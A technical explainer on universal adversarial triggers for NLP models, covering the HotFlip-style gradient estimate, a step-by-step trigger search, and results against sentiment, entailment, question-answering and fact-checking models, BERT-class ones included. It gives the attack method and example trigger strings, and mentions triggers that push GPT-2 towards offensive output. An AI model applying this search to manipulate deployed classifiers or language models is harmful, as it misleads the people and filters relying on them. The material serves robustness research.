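# Universal adversarial triggers and gradient-guided token search

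## What is a universal adversarial trigger?

A universal adversarial trigger is a short, fixed sequence of words or characters that pushes a natural language processing (NLP) model towards a chosen output, whatever text the sequence accompanies. Wallace, Feng and colleagues introduced the term in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019). In one of their examples, a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative labelled a review positive when it described its film as "visually imaginative, thematically instructive and thoroughly delightful". The classifier labelled the same review negative when the words "zoning tapping fiennes" were added to the front. These words had the same effect on most of the positive reviews in the test data, although they express no opinion of any film.

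An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, though a human reader would judge it as before. Most such attacks tailor the alteration to a single input, but a universal trigger is one string that the attacker attaches to every input.

### Tokens, embeddings, loss and gradient

Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. A token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list of numbers as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at that token's position and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector by a table that has one column of numbers for each token, which picks out that token's column, called its embedding. In the sentiment models from *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality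 Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin et al., 2013), the columns start as small random numbers, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model.

A classifier uses the embeddings to compute a probability for each possible label. The loss turns these probabilities into one number that is small when the model gives the desired output. For classification, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the desired label's probability. If an attacker wants the label "negative" and the model gives it a probability of 2%, the loss is about 3.9. A trigger that raises the probability to 90% lowers the loss to about 0.1. The attacker keeps the model fixed and changes the text to lower the loss for the wrong label, whereas ordinary training changes the model to lower the loss for the correct label.

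The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number in an embedding, and each slope measures how fast the loss rises or falls as that number changes slightly. Words have no such slope, because nothing lies between "film" and "movie" in a vocabulary. Gradient-based attacks on text therefore work with embeddings, which are points in a continuous space, and then need a way to turn a direction in that space into an actual token.

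An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs.

### The universal objective

An attack on one input starts from a model $f$, a text $x$ and a target label $y^{*}$. The attacker looks for a trigger $a$ such that $f(a; x) = y^{*}$, where the semicolon means that the trigger stands in front of the text. Whether the same tokens do anything to another text is irrelevant. Wallace and colleagues replaced this condition with an average over many texts:

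$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; L\big(f(a; x),\, y^{*}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the source of the texts (all positive film reviews, say), $L$ is the loss, $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, and $a^{*}$ is the best trigger, meaning the one that gives the target label the lowest average loss over the texts. In practice the attacker averages over a sample of texts. Wallace and colleagues built their triggers on one part of each dataset and measured the effect on another, so the test inputs were new.

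The formula does not require a trigger to succeed on every input, and a trigger with a low average loss may not have a high attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. In an invented example with three reviews, one trigger produces losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 4.0, and another produces 0.9 on all three. The second is better by the formula because its average loss is lower (0.9 against 1.4). But with two labels, the classifier switches to the attacker's label only when the loss drops below about 0.69, the value at a probability of one half. The second trigger therefore changes no labels, while the first changes two. The formula uses the loss because it is smooth, whereas success on an input jumps from 0 to 1 and so gives no useful gradient.

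The attacker has to choose the trigger's length in advance and make sure the trigger leaves the correct answer unchanged. Longer triggers work better, but shorter ones are easier to overlook. The formula doesn't protect the correct answer, since it allows words like "awful", so Wallace and colleagues used a word list to bar sentiment words from their film-review triggers. For other tasks it is less clear which words to bar, since adding "nobody" can change what a sentence claims.

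Trying every sequence is impractical. A vocabulary of 30,000 words yields 27 trillion three-word sequences, and the attacker would have to test each one on many texts. Wallace and colleagues used the gradient to narrow the search.

### The three datasets

In most of the early experiments the texts come from one of three public datasets, all from Stanford University.

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), by Socher and colleagues, contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews. Three people rated each of its 215,154 phrases from very negative to very positive. Wallace and colleagues used a version with only two labels, positive and negative, and put the trigger in front of each review.

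*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) presented the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 pairs of sentences. The first sentence, the premise, is a photo caption. Paid online workers, who did not see the photo, wrote the second sentence, the hypothesis. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence that must be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that may be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as one that must be false (contradiction). A model must predict the label from the two sentences. The trigger goes in front of the hypothesis.

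The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests reading comprehension. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a span of words from the passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity", which appears in a passage about weather. Because a model built for this task can only answer with words from the passage, an attacker who wants a particular answer has to include it in the trigger and insert the trigger into the passage.

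### Why universality matters

An attacker who tailors the alteration to each input must run a new search for every text, with access to the model each time. A trigger takes one search, after which the attacker needs no access to the target model, only the ability to add a few words to the text it will process. Wallace and colleagues imagine someone adding a sentence to a fake news article so that a filter classifies it as legitimate, or editing a web page so that a question-answering system gives a vulgar reply. They also point out that once a trigger is in circulation, people who could not have found it themselves can use it. The search assumes white-box access, but the attacker may be able to run it on their own model, trained on similar data, and hope that the trigger also works on the target.

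Universality also has drawbacks for the attacker. One string must work on thousands of unrelated texts, so it cannot exploit the peculiarities of any of them, and defenders can look for a string that keeps recurring. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) adds that the word sequences from the early attacks on text are meaningless, so people can easily spot them.

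Because a trigger does not depend on context, it is useful for studying models as well as for attacking them. An alteration tailored to one input may succeed because of some accident of that input, but if the same three words change the label of most positive reviews, the model must have learned something general about those words. Researchers can then look for its source in the training data.

### Origins in image and text attacks

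The idea of a universal attack began with images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern $v$ that changes a classifier's label for most natural images when added to them. The pattern's size $\|v\|_p$ may not exceed a fixed limit $\xi$. The classifier must also give $x+v$ a different label from $x$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ for a randomly picked natural image $x$, where the attacker sets $\delta$ in advance. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that would carry the image across the classifier's decision boundary, then shrinks the pattern if its size exceeds $\xi$.

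In one setting, the patterns changed no pixel value by more than 10, while the largest value in an average image is about 250. Patterns computed from 10,000 images changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 other images, depending on which of six networks they targeted. For one network, a pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories, changed the labels of more than 30% of new images. Patterns made for one network also changed 39% to 74% of the labels on another. This early evidence of transfer gave Wallace and colleagues a reason to expect the same of text.

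The requirement that a change be small has no direct counterpart in language. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after a faint change to every pixel, but changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided the problem by leaving the original text intact and adding to it. One SQuAD question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage names John Elway. Jia and Liang appended the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model answered "Jeff Dean". The added sentence resembles the question but does not contradict the right answer. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability because the models failed to react to changes that greatly alter meaning, whereas image classifiers react to changes that don't affect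 it.

Such sentences reduced the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75% to 36%. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. Human scores fell by only 3.4 points when Jia and Liang added one sentence picked at random from those that human checkers had approved.

A second version of the attack dropped grammar. It began with ten random common words and went through the positions in random order. At each position it tried twenty other common words and all the words of the question, and kept the one that lowered the model's performance most. Average F1 on four models fell to 7%. The search needed only the model's probabilities for the possible answers, but it could take thousands of queries for one question and had to be repeated for the next. Even the variant that needed no access to the model used a different sentence for each question. So by 2017 an attack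 already replaced an inserted string word by word, but it did not use gradients or produce a universal string.

Two other groups worked on universal attacks on text at about the same time as Wallace and colleagues. One of them, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, shared two members with the team behind the image work. Their paper, *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, also searches for a sequence of words to insert into any input, and minimises the same kind of expected loss. The method moves the embedding of each inserted word a step along the gradient, then replaces the word with the one whose embedding is closest in direction to the result. On a classifier that sorts news items into four categories, inserting the single word "abandonware" at the beginning cut accuracy from 93% to 50%, while five random words lowered it by only about 5%. But the single-word result depends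 heavily on the model. On two other networks of the same family, one word left accuracy at 88% to 89%, and it took five to bring both down to 25%, the accuracy of guessing.

Gao and Oates (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, stayed closer to the image attack. Their perturbation is a single small vector, rather than a sequence of words, and it is added to the embedding of every token in the text. On a version of SST it reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 93% to 59%, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. An attacker can't type such a vector as text, however, and would have to change the embeddings inside the model while it runs. Gao and Oates also turned the vector into text by swapping one word in each sentence for the word nearest to its shifted embedding. For a model that judges whether sentences are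 grammatical, "the bears sniffed" became "a bears sniffed", and the label changed from acceptable to unacceptable. As Gao and Oates point out, the new sentence is ungrammatical, so the model was arguably right.

Wallace and colleagues kept the word sequence and the expected loss, but extended the attack from classifiers to question answering and to GPT-2, a model that generates text. They also tried a search much like that of Behjati and colleagues, which steps along the gradient and then jumps to the nearest embedding, but dropped it because a simpler use of the gradient converged faster.

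## How does the gradient-guided search find a trigger?

Wallace and colleagues settled on a search that uses a gradient to quickly estimate how the loss would change if each vocabulary word were placed at a given position in the trigger. The search then runs the model on the few words with the best estimates to measure the actual loss, and keeps the word that lowers it most. The estimate comes from HotFlip, an attack that changes single characters of a text.

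### Why ordinary gradient descent fails

Gradient descent lowers a loss by moving every number a small step in the direction that reduces it, then computing the gradient again at the new point. It suits images because a picture with slightly different pixel values is still a picture. It also lowers the loss when applied to the embedding of a trigger word, but it almost always ends at a point that is not the embedding of any word, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words occupies only 30,000 points in a space that often has hundreds of dimensions.

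Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran into this problem when they attacked a classifier of film reviews. They got round it by using only the signs of the gradient, which show whether each of the 128 numbers in an embedding should go up or down. The attack then searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose difference from the current word best matched these directions. By replacing about 9 of the roughly 71 words in each review, it made the classifier mislabel all 2,000 of its training reviews. For example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". But signs discard magnitudes, so a word that differs from the current one by a tiny amount in every right direction counts as a perfect match, even if swapping it in hardly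 changes the loss.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the sizes of the slopes as well as their signs. It attacked a classifier that reads text character by character, and looked for the character change, or flip, that most increases the loss for the correct label. Trying every flip in a 200-character text with an alphabet of 70 would take nearly 14,000 runs of the model. HotFlip instead estimates each flip's effect from one forward pass, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

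The derivation is the same for characters and words. Suppose the attacker considers replacing the token $c$ at some position with $w$. If $o_c$ and $o_w$ are the one-hot vectors of the two tokens, the swap adds $v = o_w - o_c$ to the input. This vector has $-1$ in the entry for $c$, $+1$ in the entry for $w$ and zeros elsewhere.

Only one-hot vectors correspond to text, but the model's arithmetic works for any vector, such as 0.99 of "film" plus 0.01 of "movie". The loss therefore has a slope for every entry of the one-hot vector, including the entries for tokens that appear nowhere in the text. The slope $h_w$ measures how fast the loss changes as the model receives a little of $w$ on top of $c$.

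A Taylor expansion describes a smooth function near a point. It starts with the function's value there, adds the slope times the distance moved, and goes on with terms in the square and higher powers of the distance. The first-order estimate stops after the slope:

$$L(o_c + v) \approx L(o_c) + h^\top v = L(o_c) + h_w - h_c$$

The dot product $h^\top v$ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. Because $v$ has only two nonzero entries, the estimated change in loss is the difference between two slopes. HotFlip picks the flip with the largest difference. An attacker who wants to lower a loss, as in the trigger search, picks the flip with the smallest difference, which is usually negative.

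Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, who attacked translation systems, wrote the estimate in terms of embeddings. Let $e_c$ and $e_w$ be the embeddings of the two tokens and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Then

$$L(e_w) - L(e_c) \approx (e_w - e_c)^\top g$$

Both formulas give the same number. If $E$ is the embedding table and $o_c$ is the one-hot vector for token $c$, then $e_c = E\,o_c$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $o_c$ is $h = E^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to $e_c$. Each entry of $h$ is the dot product of a token's embedding with $g$, so $h_w = e_w^\top g$ and $h_c = e_c^\top g$. Therefore $h_w - h_c = (e_w - e_c)^\top g$.

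The embedding form is the practical one because the attacker can score the whole vocabulary by multiplying the embedding table by the gradient. With 30,000 words and embeddings of 300 numbers, that takes 9 million multiplications for each position. Michel and colleagues point out that this takes no more computation than a translation model already does when it scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the estimate further by dropping the term $e_c^\top g$, which is the same for every candidate at a given position and so does not affect their ranking. The term matters only when an attacker compares swaps at different positions, as HotFlip does when it looks for the best flip anywhere in a text.

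Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a news classifier. In an article about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. When HotFlip could alter up to 10% of an article's characters, the classifier mislabeled more than nine in ten articles with at least 90% confidence.

The same method was much less effective when it replaced whole words. A new word can change what a review means, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and they excluded common function words. Under these rules, they could flip the label of only 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. A trigger search does not need these rules, because it leaves the original text unchanged.

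### When the estimate picks the wrong word

The estimate is accurate for small moves, but a swap moves the embedding all the way to another word, so the estimate can be wrong. For example, suppose that each embedding has only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and that the loss is $(x-1)^2 + y^2$. The current word is at $(0,0)$, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is $(-2, 0)$. The vocabulary contains three possible replacements.

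| Word | Embedding | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −2 | −1 |
| B | (3, 0) | −6 | +3 |
| C | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | −0.5 |

An attacker who relies on the gradient alone picks B, which raises the loss from 1 to 4. The loss falls at first in the direction of B, but it reaches its lowest point at A and then rises again, and the gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect that rise. If the attacker instead computes the true loss for the two words with the best estimates, B and A, they pick A and the loss drops to 0.

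Multiplying out the loss gives $1 - 2x + x^2 + y^2$. The estimate keeps the term $-2x$ and drops $x^2 + y^2$, the squared distance from the current word. For B the dropped part is 9, which outweighs the predicted gain of 6. In a real model the error also depends on the direction of the move and can have either sign, but the estimate still has no penalty for distance. A word with a long embedding that points roughly the right way can therefore score very well even if it is far outside the region where the estimate holds.

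One remedy is to consider only nearby words. Michel and colleagues did this in their attacks on translation models, allowing a word to change only into one of its ten nearest neighbours. They mainly wanted to preserve the sentence's meaning, but they note that the first-order estimate is also more likely to hold over short distances. The restriction weakened the attack, which reduced a measure of translation quality by 15% on one French-to-English model, compared with 26% for the unrestricted attack. Checking a shortlist with the true loss instead keeps distant words available and discards the bad ones.

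### The algorithm step by step

To turn positive reviews negative with a trigger of three words, Wallace and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Fill the trigger with a neutral word, so that it reads "the the the".
2. Put the trigger in front of every review in a batch of positive reviews, and compute the average loss for the label "negative".
3. Compute the gradient of this average loss with respect to the embedding at each of the three positions.
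4. At each position, score the whole vocabulary by dot products with the gradient. Keep the $k$ words with the lowest scores as the candidate set.
5. Go to the leftmost position, try each of its candidates in the trigger, and run the model on the batch to get the true loss. Keep the best trigger, or the best few.
6. Do the same at the next position, and so on to the end of the trigger. Then return to step 2 with another batch, until the loss stops falling.

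With this procedure, "the the the" eventually became "zoning tapping fiennes".

Step 3 makes the search universal by averaging gradients over the batch. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so one dot product with the averaged gradient estimates how a swap would change the batch's average loss. The attacker therefore scores the vocabulary once per position, however many reviews the batch contains. Gradients can also be averaged across models, as Wallace and colleagues did with two different models for their entailment triggers.

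The search can sometimes find a trigger using a single text instead of a batch, but this does not always work. Li and colleagues worried that the gradient for one text is unreliable, since a tiny change to an input can change a network's prediction. They therefore made ten variants of the text's embeddings, for example by adding slight random noise, and combined their gradients. On SST, against a recurrent network, which reads a text one word after another, the noisy copies and the ordinary search with batches of real texts both had an attack success rate of 53%. On a dataset of Yelp reviews, against a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of neighbouring words, the ordinary search succeeded on every text and the single-text versions on none.

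The shortlist in step 4 eliminates most of the model runs. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, testing every word at each of three positions would take 90,000 runs on the batch, while testing 20 candidates per position takes 60. The search computes the gradient only once per round, while the old trigger is still in place, so the estimates for the third word are somewhat out of date if the first two have changed. HotFlip avoids this by computing a new gradient after every flip, but it ranks its sequences of flips by adding up the estimates and doesn't test each candidate with the true loss.

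Only the loss changes from task to task. For question answering, the trigger contains a fixed false answer, and the search changes only the words around it. The loss is the sum of the cross-entropies for the words where the model's answer starts and ends. For GPT-2, the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to a set of offensive texts.

### Candidates and beams

In step 5, a greedy search keeps only the best trigger at each position, so it can discard a word that is mediocre by itself but would have worked well with a word further to the right. A beam search keeps several of the best triggers. With a beam of 5 and 20 candidate words per position, the search tests 20 triggers at the first position and keeps 5. At the second position it combines each of the 5 with 20 new words, tests these 100 triggers, and again keeps 5.

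Wallace and colleagues used small values throughout because they had few graphics processors, and they suspected that larger ones would give better triggers.

| Target | Starting trigger | Candidates per position | Beam size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, whole words | "the the the" | 20 | 1 |
| Sentiment, ELMo embeddings | "aaaa" | 20 | 3 |
| Entailment | "the" | 40 | 1 |
| Question answering | "the" repeated around the fixed answer | 20 | 5 |
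| GPT-2 | "a a a a a a" | 100 | 1 |

The starting trigger made little difference. Starting from the word closest to the average of all embeddings gave similar results, as did several random starts. The random starts also reached similar final losses, so Wallace and colleagues conclude that a model has many effective triggers.

On a sentiment model with a five-word trigger and a beam of 1, testing more candidates with the true loss greatly improved the attack. A wider beam helped a lot in question answering but little or not at all in classification. Wallace and colleagues do not explain why, but one plausible reason is that a word can push a classifier towards a label more or less by itself, while the words around a false answer have to work together to make it look like the right one.

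A separate experiment with HotFlip also supports the exact check. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) used HotFlip to alter characters in abusive comments until a classifier no longer labelled them toxic. Because the gradient's estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct", they also built a slower version, HotFlip+, which uses the gradient to narrow down the possible flips and then runs the classifier on many of those that remain. They counted the flips each version needed per comment.

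| Version | All comments | Comments without repeated profanities (85%) |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, beam 1 | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| HotFlip, beam 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip+, beam 3 | 3.2 | 1.66 |

For most comments, the wider beam barely reduced the number of flips, whereas the exact check cut it by about a quarter. The wider beam helped on the difficult comments, which consist mostly of repeated profanities and need many flips. HotFlip+ took about four times as long per flip as HotFlip with a beam of 10. These attacks altered one comment at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about triggers, but the pattern fits what Wallace and colleagues found for classification.

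Other evidence on beam search is mixed. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that greedy search did clearly worse than beam search on their news classifier, especially when they required the model to be confident in the wrong label. For machine translation, Wallace and colleagues cite a later study by Ebrahimi's group as evidence that beam search helps, while Michel and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that greedy search is good enough. Both readings can be right if beam search gives a real improvement that is too small to justify the extra computation, which was important to Michel and colleagues because they wanted to generate attacks during training.

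### Models without a fixed list of words

Scoring the vocabulary requires a table with one fixed embedding per word, which some models lack. ELMo, for example, is a network that computes a word's embedding from the sentence around it, so "bank" gets one embedding beside "river" and another beside "loan". Wallace and colleagues therefore searched over characters, whose embeddings in ELMo do not depend on context. They inserted a single four-character word, starting with "aaaa", and restricted the choice to 94 ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. This excluded unusual symbols such as "£" and the special markers ELMo uses for the beginning and end of a word.

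Models such as GPT-2 present a different difficulty because they read sub-words, which are frequent strings of characters that may be whole words or fragments. The search finds a sequence of these tokens, but an attacker can only supply text, and the software that splits text into tokens may produce a different sequence. Li and colleagues give an example from BERT, whose vocabulary marks a fragment that continues a word with "##". If the search chooses "##oot" and the attacker types it out, the software splits it into "#", "o" and "##ot", so the model reads three tokens that the search never tested.

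Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by turning the trigger back into text after every swap and splitting it into tokens again, so that the next round started from the tokens the model would receive. They found that the problem rarely affected the search for triggers of three to six tokens. Li and colleagues avoided it by allowing only whole words as replacements. Whole words make up 76.6% of BERT's vocabulary, and the restricted attack performed about as well as the unrestricted one.

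### Stepping along the gradient and jumping to the nearest word

The alternative search steps from the current embedding to $e_c - \alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and then projects the result to the nearest real embedding. Wallace and colleagues dropped this method, but Behjati and colleagues used it, starting from random words, updating the trigger after each text, and projecting each trigger word independently. Behjati and colleagues measured nearness by cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors, whereas Wallace and colleagues used straight-line distance.

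With straight-line distance, the projection has a close relationship to the first-order estimate. The squared distance from the point $e_c - \alpha g$ to a candidate $e_w$ is

$$\|e_w - e_c + \alpha g\|^2 = \|e_w - e_c\|^2 + 2\alpha\,(e_w - e_c)^\top g + \alpha^2\|g\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every word. Dropping it and dividing by $2\alpha$ shows that the nearest word is the one with the smallest value of

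$$(e_w - e_c)^\top g + \frac{\|e_w - e_c\|^2}{2\alpha}$$

The projection ranks words by the first-order estimate plus a penalty for distance from the current word. When the step is large, the penalty is negligible and the ranking almost matches the one from the estimate alone. A small step makes the penalty so heavy that the projection keeps the current word.

In the two-number example, the search stays at the current word if the step size is below 0.25. It moves to A if the step size is between 0.25 and 1, and to B if it is above 1. At 0.5, the penalty equals the squared distance that the first-order estimate leaves out, so the projection ranks the words by their true change in loss. This works only because the example's loss curves equally in all directions. An attacker on a real model cannot know the right step size beforehand. Cosine similarity would not help here either, because A and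 B lie in the same direction and would tie.

Wallace and colleagues dropped projection because it converged more slowly, but they give no figures for the difference and do not explain it. One possible reason is that some of projection's steps are too short to reach a new word. Slower convergence also doesn't show whether projection would find a weaker trigger if it ran for longer.

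## What do triggers do to classifiers, entailment models and question answering?

A trigger's effect varies widely with the task and the label under attack. In experiments by Wallace and colleagues (2019), a single word made entailment models misjudge nearly every example of one label but only a small share of another. Three words changed about two thirds of a classifier's correct predictions on positive film reviews. In question answering, a trigger of about ten tokens made the model give the attacker's chosen answer to 32% to 48% of questions, depending on the question type.

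### Film reviews

Wallace and colleagues attacked two sentiment classifiers that use a recurrent network to read the review in both directions. One looks up a fixed embedding for each word, and the other takes its embeddings from ELMo. Without a trigger, the classifiers labelled 86.4% and 89.6% of reviews correctly. The word-level attack was subject to the word list that barred sentiment words.

| Classifier | Attack | Trigger | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
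|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed embeddings | Positive to negative | "zoning tapping fiennes" | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Fixed embeddings | Negative to positive | "comedy comedy blutarsky" | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| ELMo embeddings | Positive to negative | `u^{b` | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| ELMo embeddings | Negative to positive | `m&s~` | 90.1% | 52.2% |

Each accuracy figure covers only the reviews with the label under attack. Because there are only two labels, the attack success rate is 100% minus the accuracy. With "zoning tapping fiennes" in front, the classifier labelled 70.9% of positive reviews negative. It mislabelled 13.8% of them without the trigger, so the trigger raised the error rate by 57 percentage points.

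Longer triggers were more effective, but each extra word added less. One word reduced accuracy on positive reviews by about 40 points, to 46%, and the next nine reduced it by about 33 more, to 13%.

The results don't show that context-dependent embeddings protect a model, because the two classifiers fared about the same against triggers of equal length. A single four-character word left the ELMo classifier's accuracy just above one half, and one word left the other classifier at 46%.

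The ban on sentiment words makes a large difference to such figures. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the search on SST, and the triggers they report are plain sentiment words. They also tried four simpler ways to choose a trigger:

- random search, which draws words from the vocabulary and keeps those that give the best loss;
- a few obvious words picked by hand;
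- the most frequent words in the training reviews with the target label, leaving out common words such as "movie";
- a small step along the gradient followed by a jump to the nearest embedding.

| Method | Trigger for positive reviews | Accuracy | Trigger for negative reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | | 91.0% | | 89.3% |
| 2019 search | "sucks lifeless lifeless" | 8.6% | "vividly thought-provoking captivating" | 9.3% |
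| Random search | "pointless sooooo lifeless" | 11.3% | "captivates unforgettable sensual" | 20.3% |
| Picked by hand | "bad bad bad" | 37.8% | "positive positive" | 47.2% |
| Most frequent words | "bad much characters" | 38.1% | "good funny comedy" | 44.2% |
| Step and jump | "not its forefront" | 68.0% | "above fascinates fascinating" | 39.0% |

A review that opens with "sucks lifeless lifeless" contains a negative opinion, so a classifier that labels it negative has not clearly made a mistake. Only the 2019 search was barred from using such words, so it is unfair to compare its results with those of Arockiaraj and colleagues, who call the two directly comparable because they used the same dataset and split.

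The gradient matters less when the search can use sentiment words. Random search came within three points of the gradient search on positive reviews and within eleven on negative ones, probably because a film-review vocabulary contains many strongly worded adjectives and most of them work. The 2019 list of banned words left out "comedy" because it expresses no opinion, even though it is among the three most frequent words in the positive reviews. The trigger that Wallace and colleagues found for making negative reviews look positive contains "comedy" twice.

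The poor results of the step-and-jump method suggest that it finds weaker triggers rather than only converging more slowly. But the comparison is not conclusive, because a small step often leaves the current word as the nearest one, and a larger step might have done better.

This 2026 re-run uses a dataset from 2013, and it is more a check of the search than a test of recent classifiers. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) attacked a newer architecture, DistilBERT, which is a smaller version of BERT. Five tokens cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and ten cut it to 0.4%. On negative reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 10% with five tokens and to 1.6% with ten. The 2019 classifier still labelled 13% of positive reviews correctly against a ten-word trigger, so DistilBERT looks more vulnerable,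 but that holds only if Subhash and colleagues also kept sentiment words out of the search.

### Entailment

For entailment, Wallace and colleagues put one word in front of the hypothesis. They searched for this word using the averaged gradients of two models, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) and the Decomposable Attention model (DA). They left a third model, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, out of the search and used it to test transfer.

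The five best triggers for entailment examples left DA with almost no correct answers. Because the task has three labels, accuracy does not indicate which wrong label DA chose, so the table shows how often it chose each one.

| Word before the hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96% | 8.58% | 89.46% |
| "nobody" | 99.43% | 0.42% | 0.15% |
| "never" | 95.90% | 3.03% | 1.07% |
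| "sad" | 5.31% | 94.19% | 0.50% |
| "scared" | 4.96% | 94.30% | 0.74% |
| "championship" | 1.54% | 98.40% | 0.06% |

Each trigger word pushes nearly all the examples to one particular wrong label, so an attacker can choose whether the model wrongly answers "neutral" or "contradiction".

The paper's best-known result is a fall in entailment accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% when the trigger "championship" is added. Both figures are averages over three models. ESIM, DA and the ELMo version of DA scored 89.49%, 89.46% and 90.88% without a trigger, and 0.83%, 0.06% and 0.77% with "championship". The trigger "nobody" lowers the average slightly further, to 0.23%. The search used only ESIM and DA, so the 0.55% average combines white-box results with transfer to the ELMo model, but the two white-box models alone would give almost the same result.

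Neutral examples were nearly as easy to attack as entailment examples on ESIM, but harder on DA. The five most effective words lowered accuracy on neutral examples by an average of 81 points for ESIM and 64 for DA. "Nobody" was again the most effective, cutting accuracy to 0.5% for ESIM and 8.5% for DA, which labelled 91.5% of the neutral examples as contradictions.

Triggers were far less effective on contradiction examples. The five best words lowered accuracy by an average of 8 points on ESIM and 18 on DA. The word "joyously" reduced DA's accuracy from 84.8% to 70.9%. The models labelled nearly all of the newly misclassified examples neutral, and the share that DA labelled as entailment fell from 5.1% to almost nothing. The search easily found words that made a model label entailed hypotheses as neutral or contradictory, but it found none that made the model more likely to label a contradictory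 hypothesis as entailed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the hypothesis shares many words with the premise, an overlap that a fixed trigger cannot create.

Arguably, some of these changes are not errors. If "nobody" changes the meaning of the hypothesis, the hypothesis may no longer follow from the premise, and "contradiction" could be the right answer. Adding "sad" may well make a hypothesis neutral, because a photo caption rarely settles whether anyone is sad. "Championship" is better evidence of a fault in the models, because it is hard to see what it would add to the meaning of a sentence about dogs in a field.

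### Fact checking

In fact checking, a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or gives too little information. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, used the 2019 search to attack such a model. The model was RoBERTa, a language model of the same type as BERT, trained further on FEVER, a dataset of claims and evidence. The trigger was one word in front of the claim.

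They measured performance with a form of F1 that differs from the word-overlap score for question answering. For each label, the score combines how often the model is right when it assigns that label with the share of claims with that label that it identifies. The overall score is the average across labels, and it fell from 0.866 to 0.602. The drop varied widely among the six possible attacks, each averaged here over its ten best triggers.

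| True label | Label the attacker wants | F1 without trigger | F1 with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 |
| Supported | Not enough information | 0.938 | 0.611 |
| Refuted | Supported | 0.846 | 0.749 |
| Refuted | Not enough information | 0.846 | 0.715 |
| Not enough information | Refuted | 0.817 | 0.685 |
| Not enough information | Supported | 0.817 | 0.793 |

The pattern matches the one for entailment. A single word readily turns "supported" into "refuted" but hardly ever turns anything into "supported".

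Atanasova and colleagues give a reason to distrust the large drop in the first row. The three best triggers for each of the six attacks made 18 in total, and eight of these were negation words such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither". Adding such a word to the front of a claim that the evidence supports can make the claim false, and then "refuted" is the correct label. The researchers also used a separate model to score how similar each claim was to its original in meaning. The scores fell furthest on the attack from "supported" to "refuted", which did the most damage.

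The strongest trigger, "only", reduced F1 to 0.014. It can change the truth of a claim even though it isn't a negation. For example, evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean supports the claim "Cyprus is a major tourist destination", but not "Only Cyprus is a major tourist destination".

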